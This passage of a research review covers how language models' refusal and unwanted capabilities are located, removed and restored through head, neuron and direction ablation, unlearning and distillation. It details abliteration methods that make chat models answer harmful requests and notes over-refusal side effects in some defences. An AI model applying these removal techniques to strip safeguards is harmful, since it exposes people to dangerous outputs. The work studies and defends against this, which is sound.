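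In other work, researchers choose where to restore the lost function. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) describes a method for models with weights pruned throughout their attention and MLP layers. It estimates the main parts of the signal that each attention head has lost and adds them back to that head's output. The method restores much of the performance, but it doesn't show where the function would have settled if training could have moved it anywhere in the model.

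Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, mapped a circuit after pruning but did not retrain the model. They pruned GPT-2 small in 12 ways and checked the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit each time. When they removed the half of the attention heads with the smallest weights, the removed heads included the name movers and backup heads, and accuracy fell to 45.7%, slightly below chance.

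Pruning 30% of the MLP neurons did more damage. All 26 heads were still there, but the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Name mover 9.9 now put 0.60 of its attention on the wrong name and 0.12 on the right one. The heads could still copy, but the damaged MLP layers no longer supplied the information needed to choose between the names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the removal of the largest neurons, but the method they describe removes the smallest.

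Retraining would probably have different results for these two kinds of damage. Other heads would have to learn to copy names if the name movers were gone, but if the name movers were intact but misdirected, training could repair their input and leave the function where it was, as it did in the corrupted circuits of Chhabra and colleagues. No one has yet retrained both kinds of model to test this.

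Pruning on this scale can also remove the components that would immediately compensate for the loss. Gupta and colleagues pruned half of the eligible heads in models of several sizes, choosing sets that included many of the ten strongest retrieval heads. Self-repair was still positive on average, but it was smaller in larger models. When they pruned random sets, self-repair varied around zero. A model that has lost half its heads may therefore depend on further training for nearly all of its recovery.

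The most detailed recent map of a circuit after pruning and training comes from a method for making circuits smaller. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, worked with eight models of up to 4 billion parameters and four tasks, including the indirect object task. He treated each model as a network of connections between components and repeated a cycle:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their effect on the task.
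2. Cut the weakest ones, by feeding the receiving component the signal from a matched prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights until the reduced network reproduces the original model's predictions.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points and the model's general language performance barely changes.

In the third step, he trained the pruned model on the original model's full predictions instead of the correct answers. Training on the answers alone could have let the pruned model relearn the task through whatever route was left, and the result would no longer have described the original computation.

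The resulting circuits were smaller than those found in models with fixed weights in 30 of 32 combinations of model and task, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the training step, the same cycle gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. On the indirect object task, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which had a role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. A circuit of similar accuracy in the unmodified model needed 61 heads, including 36 with no known role.

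Training therefore concentrated the task mostly in heads already known to perform it, though about a third of the 26 original heads dropped out and seven others were included. This agrees with the results on corrupted circuits, where the original heads were also still available.

Senthil Kumar's procedure is nearly the reverse of the one Lo and colleagues used. He cut the least important connections and kept the strongest, so the function did not have to relocate. He also required the adapted model to perform the task with every connection open, which left the other heads in place and possibly still able to contribute. A developer who wants to know where a dangerous ability would relocate needs to remove the most important heads from a large model, hold them at zero during retraining, and then ablate the candidate replacements one group at a time.

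## Refusal and other safety behaviours tied to a few components

During fine-tuning, chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. Developers want this behaviour to survive if part of the model fails or someone tampers with it, whereas they want a dangerous ability to stay gone after they prune it. Whether refusal survives depends on how many components produce it and how the remaining components respond when some are lost.

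### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the difference between chat models' average residual streams on harmful and harmless requests. This gave them a refusal direction in each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed this direction, models that normally refuse nearly all harmful requests answered many of them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

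Any number of heads and MLP layers can write along the same direction, so a single direction need not come from a single component. Some refusals also survive when the direction is removed. Llama-2 models come with a default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests in a standard test when this prompt was present and 62.9% when it was absent. The refusals that the prompt preserved must therefore have reached the output by another route. The prompt made little difference in Qwen models.

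*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a similar imbalance for another values-related behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding one direction raised the behaviour's frequency from 0% to 86%. Removing the direction more than halved how often the behaviour occurred naturally but did not eliminate it, so a direction can be enough to trigger a behaviour without being its only cause.

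Later work divides refusal further. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that detecting harm is separate from refusing, so a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals based on missing abilities or unclear requests. Several refusal components remained after ablation.

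*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusing because a request is harmful with refusing because the answer is unknown, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts and six models. The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. The signals specific to each type emerged mainly in the last layers. Ablating ten selected heads weakened the signal specific to missing knowledge more than ablating random heads did. Some late heads may therefore affect the reason a model gives for refusing more than the refusal itself.

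### Why experimenters remove the direction at every layer

Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at one layer but removed it at every layer and token position, probably because later layers can write it again. Removing it at one layer deletes only what earlier components have written, so a later head can still attend to the harmful words and add a new refusal signal.

This explanation is inferred from how the residual stream works, but it fits the single-layer compensation seen in the Chinchilla model. The later signal could also be redundancy, if the head writes the same amount in the intact model. Removing the direction everywhere blocks both self-repair and redundancy, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

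A July 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B estimated a separate refusal direction for each of the 32 layers and removed each one at its own layer. The model then complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests. When the layer with the clearest signal was left untouched, the model still complied with 98. The results suggest that refusal is distributed redundantly across layers.

The result shows that the experiment did not need to alter that layer, but it is weak evidence for redundancy, meaning that the other layers could sustain refusal without it. The next layer's direction is probably similar, so removing it would also remove most of what the untouched layer had written. The experiment also altered 31 of the 32 layers, which left almost no place for the refusal signal to persist.

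### The depth confound

If later layers can rebuild a signal, a site's apparent importance depends partly on how many layers come after it. Suppose each later layer restores 20% of whatever is still missing. If the signal is removed with ten layers to go, 11% of it is still missing at the output. With three layers to go, 51% is missing. The later site looks almost five times as important, although the same signal was removed at both sites.

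In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found a depth effect of this kind while studying 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models without chat training. The direction that represents a concept changes from layer to layer while the concept is forming. Henry compared removing the direction at the layer where the concept was most distinct with removing it just after the region where the concept forms. The later removal worked better in 341 of the 493 model-concept pairs.

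Removing the direction after it had settled seemed to work best because those sites were later in the network. When Henry compared them with control layers at similar depths, the settled sites did better in 263 of 493 cases, about what chance would produce.

The experiment did not test why later removals work better. One possible reason is that the model has fewer opportunities to rebuild what was removed. Depth can also make early ablations look more effective, because they disrupt the input to more components and may do more general damage. A claim that refusal depends on a particular layer or head therefore needs a control at the same depth.

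### How many heads does refusal need?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for safety heads, the attention heads that refusal depends on most. They ranked the heads in four chat models by how much each wrote along the refusal direction, then ablated the highest-ranked ones while the models answered 50 harmful prompts. Ablating a moderate number of heads substantially increased harmful answers. In one example, Llama-3-8B wrote a detailed harmful answer after 50 of its 1,024 heads (about 5%) were ablated.

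The researchers ranked the heads separately for each prompt, but many of the same heads ranked highest every time, mostly ones in the middle and upper layers. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier search method, Sahara, found safety heads mainly in early layers. Both results could be correct, because ranking heads by what they write along the refusal direction misses early heads that matter only through their effect on later ones.

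The ranking also ignores the sign of a head's contribution. A head that writes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that writes equally strongly for it, so the top of the list may include both. Ablating both kinds together could understate how much refusal depends on the heads that support it.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, searched neurons as well as heads. They trained a set of on–off switches to find small groups of components in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal ended refusal but left other abilities mostly intact. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers on two sets of requests, the second involving AI agents. The last column is the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

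| Components removed | Harmful answers, first set | Harmful answers, agent tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |

Removing 8.89% of the heads (about 91) damaged refusal less, and general knowledge more, than removing 0.32% of the neurons. In this model, a developer who protected only the known safety heads would leave a much smaller and more critical group of neurons unprotected. The two groups whose removal eliminated nearly all refusal differ in size and type, so neither can be the only set of components that refusal depends on.

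These findings are compatible with redundancy across layers. A few dozen heads are a small share of a model, but they can be spread over many layers, so that no single layer is essential. Several heads could also send the same signal to a small group of neurons, in which case refusal would survive the loss of some heads but not of the neurons.

### Lost refusal and broken output

A model may stop refusing only because it is too badly damaged to answer anything. Arditi and colleagues therefore searched the model's responses for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and also used a separate model to judge whether the responses were harmful.

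Qwen-7B shows why both are necessary. As Huang and colleagues removed more heads, it increasingly apologised and said it was not sure what the user meant. These replies made up 0% of its output after 50 ablations, 4% after 100, 36% after 150 and 46% after 200. A search for apologies would have counted them as refusals, and a test for harmful content would have counted them as safe. Huang and colleagues attribute them to confusion rather than a recovery of refusal. They stopped at around 200 ablated heads because the models' answers had become too short or incoherent to be useful.

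The same problem affects tests of whether a small circuit is enough for refusal. Yu and colleagues isolated a circuit with 0.32% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads and 1.38% of its neurons, and it gave no harmful answers. They conclude that the circuit carries out refusal in full. But a circuit that refused every request, or produced nonsense, would also give no harmful answers. In another of the study's experiments, a failed search produced a model that showed no harmful behaviour but scored zero in mathematics, which the researchers recognised as a collapse. A convincing test of the circuit would also have to show that it treats harmless requests differently.

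### Heads that suppress refusal

Ablating heads can also make a model safer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from the residual stream how likely a model was to refuse. On harmful requests, the estimate was high for most of the reasoning, even in models that often went on to comply, but fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

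Yin and colleagues traced this fall to a small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, that suppress refusal. Ablating about 3% of heads brought harmful outputs below 10% in poorly aligned models. Before the ablation, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 31% of direct requests and 38% of disguised ones. The rates for an 8-billion-parameter model, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were 32% and 19%.

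These heads resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which oppose the right answer in the intact model. They would be counterweights only if their opposition also changed with the strength of the refusal signal. Either way, other components can override refusal even when the components that recognise harm still work.

Removing a larger share of heads, 10%, more than doubled the classifier's estimate of refusal, but Yin and colleagues did not remove that many when generating text because doing so can make the output break down. They also say that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve.

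They therefore fine-tuned on the 700 of 40,000 safety examples in which the refusal signal fell most between the reasoning and the answer. This reduced harmful answers to 3–6% on both kinds of request, compared with 1–2.5% after training on all 40,000. Scores on a difficult knowledge test fell by one percentage point or less.

### Training more heads to refuse

One way to protect refusal during fine-tuning is to leave the components that produce it out of the training. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be more helpful, the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 95.0% to 89.3%. When they left out the refusal circuit, the share fell only to about 94.0%. This method keeps refusal in the same components, but it doesn't help if those components fail.

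The alternative is to train other components to do the same work. Huang and colleagues did this with attention head dropout, which switches off random heads during fine-tuning:

1. Collect the model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of harmless ones.
2. While the model trains on the harmful instructions, switch off each head with a probability of one half, and scale up the rest to keep the expected output the same.
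3. While it trains on the harmless instructions, leave every head on, to preserve its other abilities.

The method switches off heads in every layer during training, not only known safety heads. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers ablated the highest-ranked heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. Under one automated attack, the share of harmful answers fell from 71–100% to at most 2% in three of the models, and from 100% to 21% in the fourth, Qwen2-7B. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

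The main comparison is with the original models, which had not received the extra safety training, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from dropout. The evidence on dropout and backup heads in GPT-2 has the same problem. Harmful answers might also have risen more slowly because training changed how the model represents refusal, so that a ranking based on the refusal direction no longer picked out the most important heads. Conditional testing for backups, which measures each head again after the primary ones are removed, would help to settle this.

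### Training a model to rebuild refusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse while the refusal direction was partly missing. Their method, DeepRefusal, has four steps:

1. Find the model's refusal direction once, before training, and keep it fixed.
2. Show the model harmful requests, some of them followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.
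3. Select each layer with a probability of one half. In the selected layers, remove the direction at each token, again with a probability of one half.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses anyway, while also training it on harmless requests.

On average, a quarter of the layer and token combinations lose the direction at any one time. These combinations change constantly, so the model has to learn to restore refusal from whatever is left. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

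To test the result, Xie and colleagues calculated a new refusal direction for each trained model and removed it. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers. The middle column is for models trained on the same data, including the harmful openings, but with the direction left in place.

| Model | Original | Refusal training only | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
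| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

Ordinary refusal training barely helped, so most of the protection came from the random removals. Llama-2-7B was the exception. After training, removing its original direction produced no harmful answers, but removing the newly calculated direction produced them in 36.9% of cases. Refusal seems to have shifted to a different direction and still partly depended on it. This resembles migration, and it means a defence tested only against the old direction can look more complete than it is.

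The protection depended on how often the direction was missing during training. Xie and colleagues varied the probability used in the third step for Llama-3-8B. They measured harmful answers after removing the direction, and how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests.

| Probability of removal | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
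| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The study gives two different rates of harmful answers at a probability of 0.5, 0.2% and 3.3%. Mild damage in training had almost no effect, and the benefit appeared suddenly between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the model gained little safety and refused many more harmless requests. It may have learned to refuse on weaker evidence because the usual signal was so often missing.

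The details of the training mattered a great deal, because each kind protected mainly against the damage it imitated. When Xie and colleagues used a separate direction for each layer, or recalculated the direction as training went on, the model still gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time after the direction was removed. When they left out the harmful openings, the model withstood the removal but continued 84% of harmful answers that someone else had begun.

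The training gave some protection against attacks it had not included. Harmful answers to requests disguised as code fell from 87.1% to 0.2% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% in Mistral-7B.

### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed what a refusal looks like instead of damaging the model during training. Chat models usually refuse in one or two stock sentences, which may be why so much of the behaviour lies along one direction. The researchers used GPT-4o to help write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal began with a neutral overview of the topic, then declined the request and explained why. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions, then calculated a new refusal direction for each model and removed it.

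| Model | Refusal rate, original model | Refusal rate, extended refusals | Coherent answers after removal, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% | 96.2% |

The arrows show the change when the direction was removed. The original models lost 78 to 80 percentage points, while the retrained ones lost less than 10. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. This is supported by the fact that the retrained models still represented harmful and harmless prompts quite differently after the removal. In the retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the distance between the two groups shrank by 13%, compared with 38% in the original.

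The timing of the refusal could also explain part of the result. Researchers usually calculate the refusal direction from the tokens just before the answer begins. A model that opens with a neutral overview does not have to commit to refusing at that point, so the direction may capture less of the refusal. The signal would then appear later in the answer, but it would not necessarily be spread across more components.

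The refusal rate may also overstate how often the models refused. A judging model classified each answer as safe or unsafe, so it could have counted an answer as safe if it kept the neutral overview but dropped the refusal, or if it was incoherent. This matters most for Llama-2-7B, where about 11% of answers were incoherent after the removal and the MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. The original model stayed fully coherent and lost less than one point on MMLU. Extended refusals seem to have tied refusal more closely to the model's other abilities, so that removing refusal now damages those abilities too.

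## Removing an unwanted capability from one part of a model

Redundancy and compensation help refusal survive, but they also make unwanted capabilities harder to remove. A capability that seems gone may only be hidden, with the knowledge still in the weights but no longer reaching the output. If it returns after further training, the training may have rebuilt it in the same weights or in different ones. The model's answers alone don't show which of these happened.

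### Does it help to know where a model stores a fact?

Many editing methods assume that the best place to change a fact is the place where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that it knew. They located each fact with a technique called causal tracing:

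1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and record its internal outputs.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Paris", so that the model becomes much less likely to give the right answer.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The result is a fraction, where p is the probability of the right answer:

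tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p intact − p noisy)

They then replaced each fact with a false one by editing a single layer, and repeated this for nine different layers. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a small change to the output weights of one MLP layer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer towards 1.

If the assumption were right, edits would work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

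ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

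They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. If so, the original fact may still be in the weights after a successful edit. The study measured location before the edit and performance afterwards but did not retrain the edited models, so it cannot show whether the old facts would come back.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) retrained their models in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods mostly find the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Other components, mainly earlier MLP layers, look the fact up and add it to the residual stream. An edit to the extraction step leaves the fact in the stream, where it can still reach the output by another route.

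Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers for facts about athletes by training probes (simple classifiers) to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that the models gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing.

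Edits to the lookup layers generalized much better to multiple-choice questions, where the models picked the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after any other kind of edit. For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half, so any recovery had to come from knowledge still in the weights. The models recovered up to 63% of the facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among the three possible sports would get about a third right, so 20% is no sign of recovery if these figures are simple accuracies.

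The probes gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing, they could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers, so these edits had mostly hidden the facts. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes recovered the original sport least often. This is weaker evidence than the relearning test, because the lookup layers had themselves been chosen using probes. *LACUNA* (2026), which introduces a test bed for unlearning methods, points out a similar circularity. Nobody has an independent record of which weights hold a fact, so checking one localization method against another shows only whether the two agree.

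The relearning comparison also depends on a single task. For example, when Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sport associated with every basketball player, all the edited models relearned the original sport easily, because a model that relearns it for half the players can guess the rest. On a more varied set of facts, none of the models relearned much.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Their positive result came from locating facts differently and using a harder test. A harder test is useful because an edited model can give the new answer every time while the old one is still recoverable.

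*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes another reason for the mixed results on localization. It found that circuits in MLP layers resist migration during further training, and suggests that localization therefore helps more with factual knowledge than with skills that depend on attention, such as induction. This cannot explain why Hase's and Guo's results differ, since both edited facts in MLP layers, but it is a reason to doubt that Guo's result extends to skills.

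Factors other than location also matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, models that represented wanted and unwanted knowledge more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep. That separation is hard to create in a finished model, but a developer can build it in during training.

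### Reserving a place for unwanted knowledge

During training, each example produces gradients, which indicate how to change every weight to reduce the model's error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these gradients so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network. Their method for removing a capability has three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers before training.
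2. Train on all the data. On selected tokens in the unwanted texts, reduce or even reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on wanted text to repair side effects.

The researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories. They treated stories that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the set, as unwanted. They labelled only some of these stories, because a developer will rarely find every harmful document. With incomplete labels, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted capability than data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. This was still true after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories.

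When every forest story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU, a standard unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage with incomplete labels to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples makes the extra neurons respond to forests. These neurons then also respond to unlabelled forest stories and reduce the model's error on them, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed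 those words.

Absorption would prevent redundancy from forming, but it may not be complete, given the redundant induction heads that Singh and colleagues found.

In a larger experiment on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then removed those neurons. They retrained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and up to 20 steps on two biology documents. The table shows how much higher the loss was than before the removal.

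| Test text | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, excluding the 20 routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The removal hurt performance on ordinary text more than on biology, so it was not selective. Selectivity appeared only after retraining, which undid 98% of the damage to ordinary text and 89% of the damage to biology. The knowledge removed extends beyond the 20 words, but training on two documents for a few dozen steps was enough to restore most of the model's performance on biology.

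### What leaks into the other weights

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer for unwanted knowledge, and divided the training text into three groups.

| Training text | During the forward pass | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
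| Labelled as unwanted | All weights active | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights |
| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | All except the reserved weights |

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. This does limited damage because the model has already learned to work without those weights while training on the text labelled as wanted.

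The earlier method blocks gradients at the neurons' activations. This distorts the gradients that reach other weights, and some weights outside the reserved part can still learn from unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate every gradient normally, then discard those for the weights they want to protect.

To measure what still leaks, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, and compared the result with ordinary models trained on English and known amounts of Spanish:

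leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are very small.

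Leakage measures performance, so Shilov and colleagues also looked at where learning takes place. They switched off all masking in a trained model and measured how strongly new text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, which supports absorption. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so the separation was far from complete by this measure. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size.

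They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. To test how well the removal lasted, they retrained all the weights on a mixture of biology and other articles until the model predicted biology articles as well as a model that had learned biology normally.

| Removal method | Retraining steps to full recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
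| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |

After gradient masking, the model took about as long to relearn biology as a model that had never trained on those articles. Removal probably can't do better than that, since a model that has never learned a subject can still learn it. The quick recovery after RMU suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge.

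Masking reduced computing efficiency by about 5% to 6% and left the model slightly worse on other subjects, which could also have slowed its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that had equally poor general performance, the later part of its recovery matched that of the model trained without biology articles. They measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small cannot do anything dangerous.

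### Copying a model's behaviour into new weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to separate what a model does from what its weights contain. They trained one model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random initial weights, to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages.

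Both students learned to match the oracle almost exactly, so their answers didn't show that one of them had previously learned Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained all the models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual student relearned it much faster, while the student that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the oracle. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

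This is strong evidence that a capability can be hidden completely. The two students behaved alike, so the difference in speed must come from what was left in the weights.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) provides similar evidence by comparing unlearned models with models retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. It measured forgetting at points along a straight line between the two models' weights. For most unlearning methods, forgetting did not change smoothly along the line, even when both models were equally useful. The paper concludes that the two models usually reach similar behaviour through different mechanisms.

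A developer who wants to remove a capability usually has no oracle. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the capability with ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled the resulting model into one with random weights. The student relearned the capability more slowly than its teacher in every case, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A plausible explanation is that hidden knowledge doesn't affect the teacher's outputs, so distillation doesn't pass it to the student.

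The student model can only be as good as the teacher it is distilled from. In the arithmetic test, RMU reduced accuracy to 6.8% on multiplication and division and to 62% on addition and subtraction. Another method, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain about unwanted text, left accuracy at 1.3% and 80%, respectively. Distillation gave less protection after RMU than after this other method.

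Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights without discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

α controls how much of the old model is lost, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distilling the teacher into the damaged model then repaired it. A higher α slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute.

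The advantage was smaller in a more realistic test, which removed hazardous knowledge from Google's Gemma-2-2B. Relearning became slower, but the model's score on general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, on text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

### Removing a direction while the model trains

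A developer can also try to prevent a model from acquiring an unwanted tendency. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security flaws, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a direction in the residual stream that is linked to this behaviour. They calculated this "persona direction" like the refusal direction, but from misaligned and aligned answers.

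Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes such directions during fine-tuning. On every forward pass, it replaces the residual stream vector h with:

h′ = h − (h·p) p

Here p is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. The projection deletes whatever the model writes along p, so writing more along p cannot reduce the training error, and the model has to learn the task some other way. The developer stops removing the direction after training. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues cut misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

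DeepRefusal, the defence that teaches a model to rebuild refusal, uses almost the same operation for the opposite purpose. The behaviour a model learns without the direction depends on its training data. DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse, while the insecure-code data train it to write flawed code, which doesn't require a general tendency to misbehave.

Drake and Eberstadt repeated the method with their single persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Over three runs, 0.8% to 2.0% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% when they removed a random direction. The model still produced insecure code about as often (8.0% against 10.4%) in the run where they measured it, so it had learned the narrow task with much less of the broader misbehaviour.

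### The half that remained

Removing the direction was less effective in a model that was already misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, after which about 21% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Ablating the model's own persona direction in one band of layers lowered this to about 10%, while ablating a random direction left it at around 22%. The direction therefore contributes to the behaviour, but about half of the misaligned answers did not depend on its presence in those layers.

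Later layers may have written the direction again, or the behaviour may also use other directions. Ablating the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, which is consistent with the direction returning in later layers. But this also made the model less coherent. Incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

Drake and Eberstadt also found signs that the behaviour is spread out. They kept only the strongest components of the weight change from fine-tuning, and misalignment rose gradually as they restored more of them. Ablating a persona direction from a model trained on insecure code did not reduce the behaviour in the medical model, so it could not substitute for the medical model's own direction.

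Misaligned answers became more common when Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model's activations away from the persona direction while training it on the medical data. The rate rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model, and from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-parameter version. Pushing along random directions did not increase the rate.

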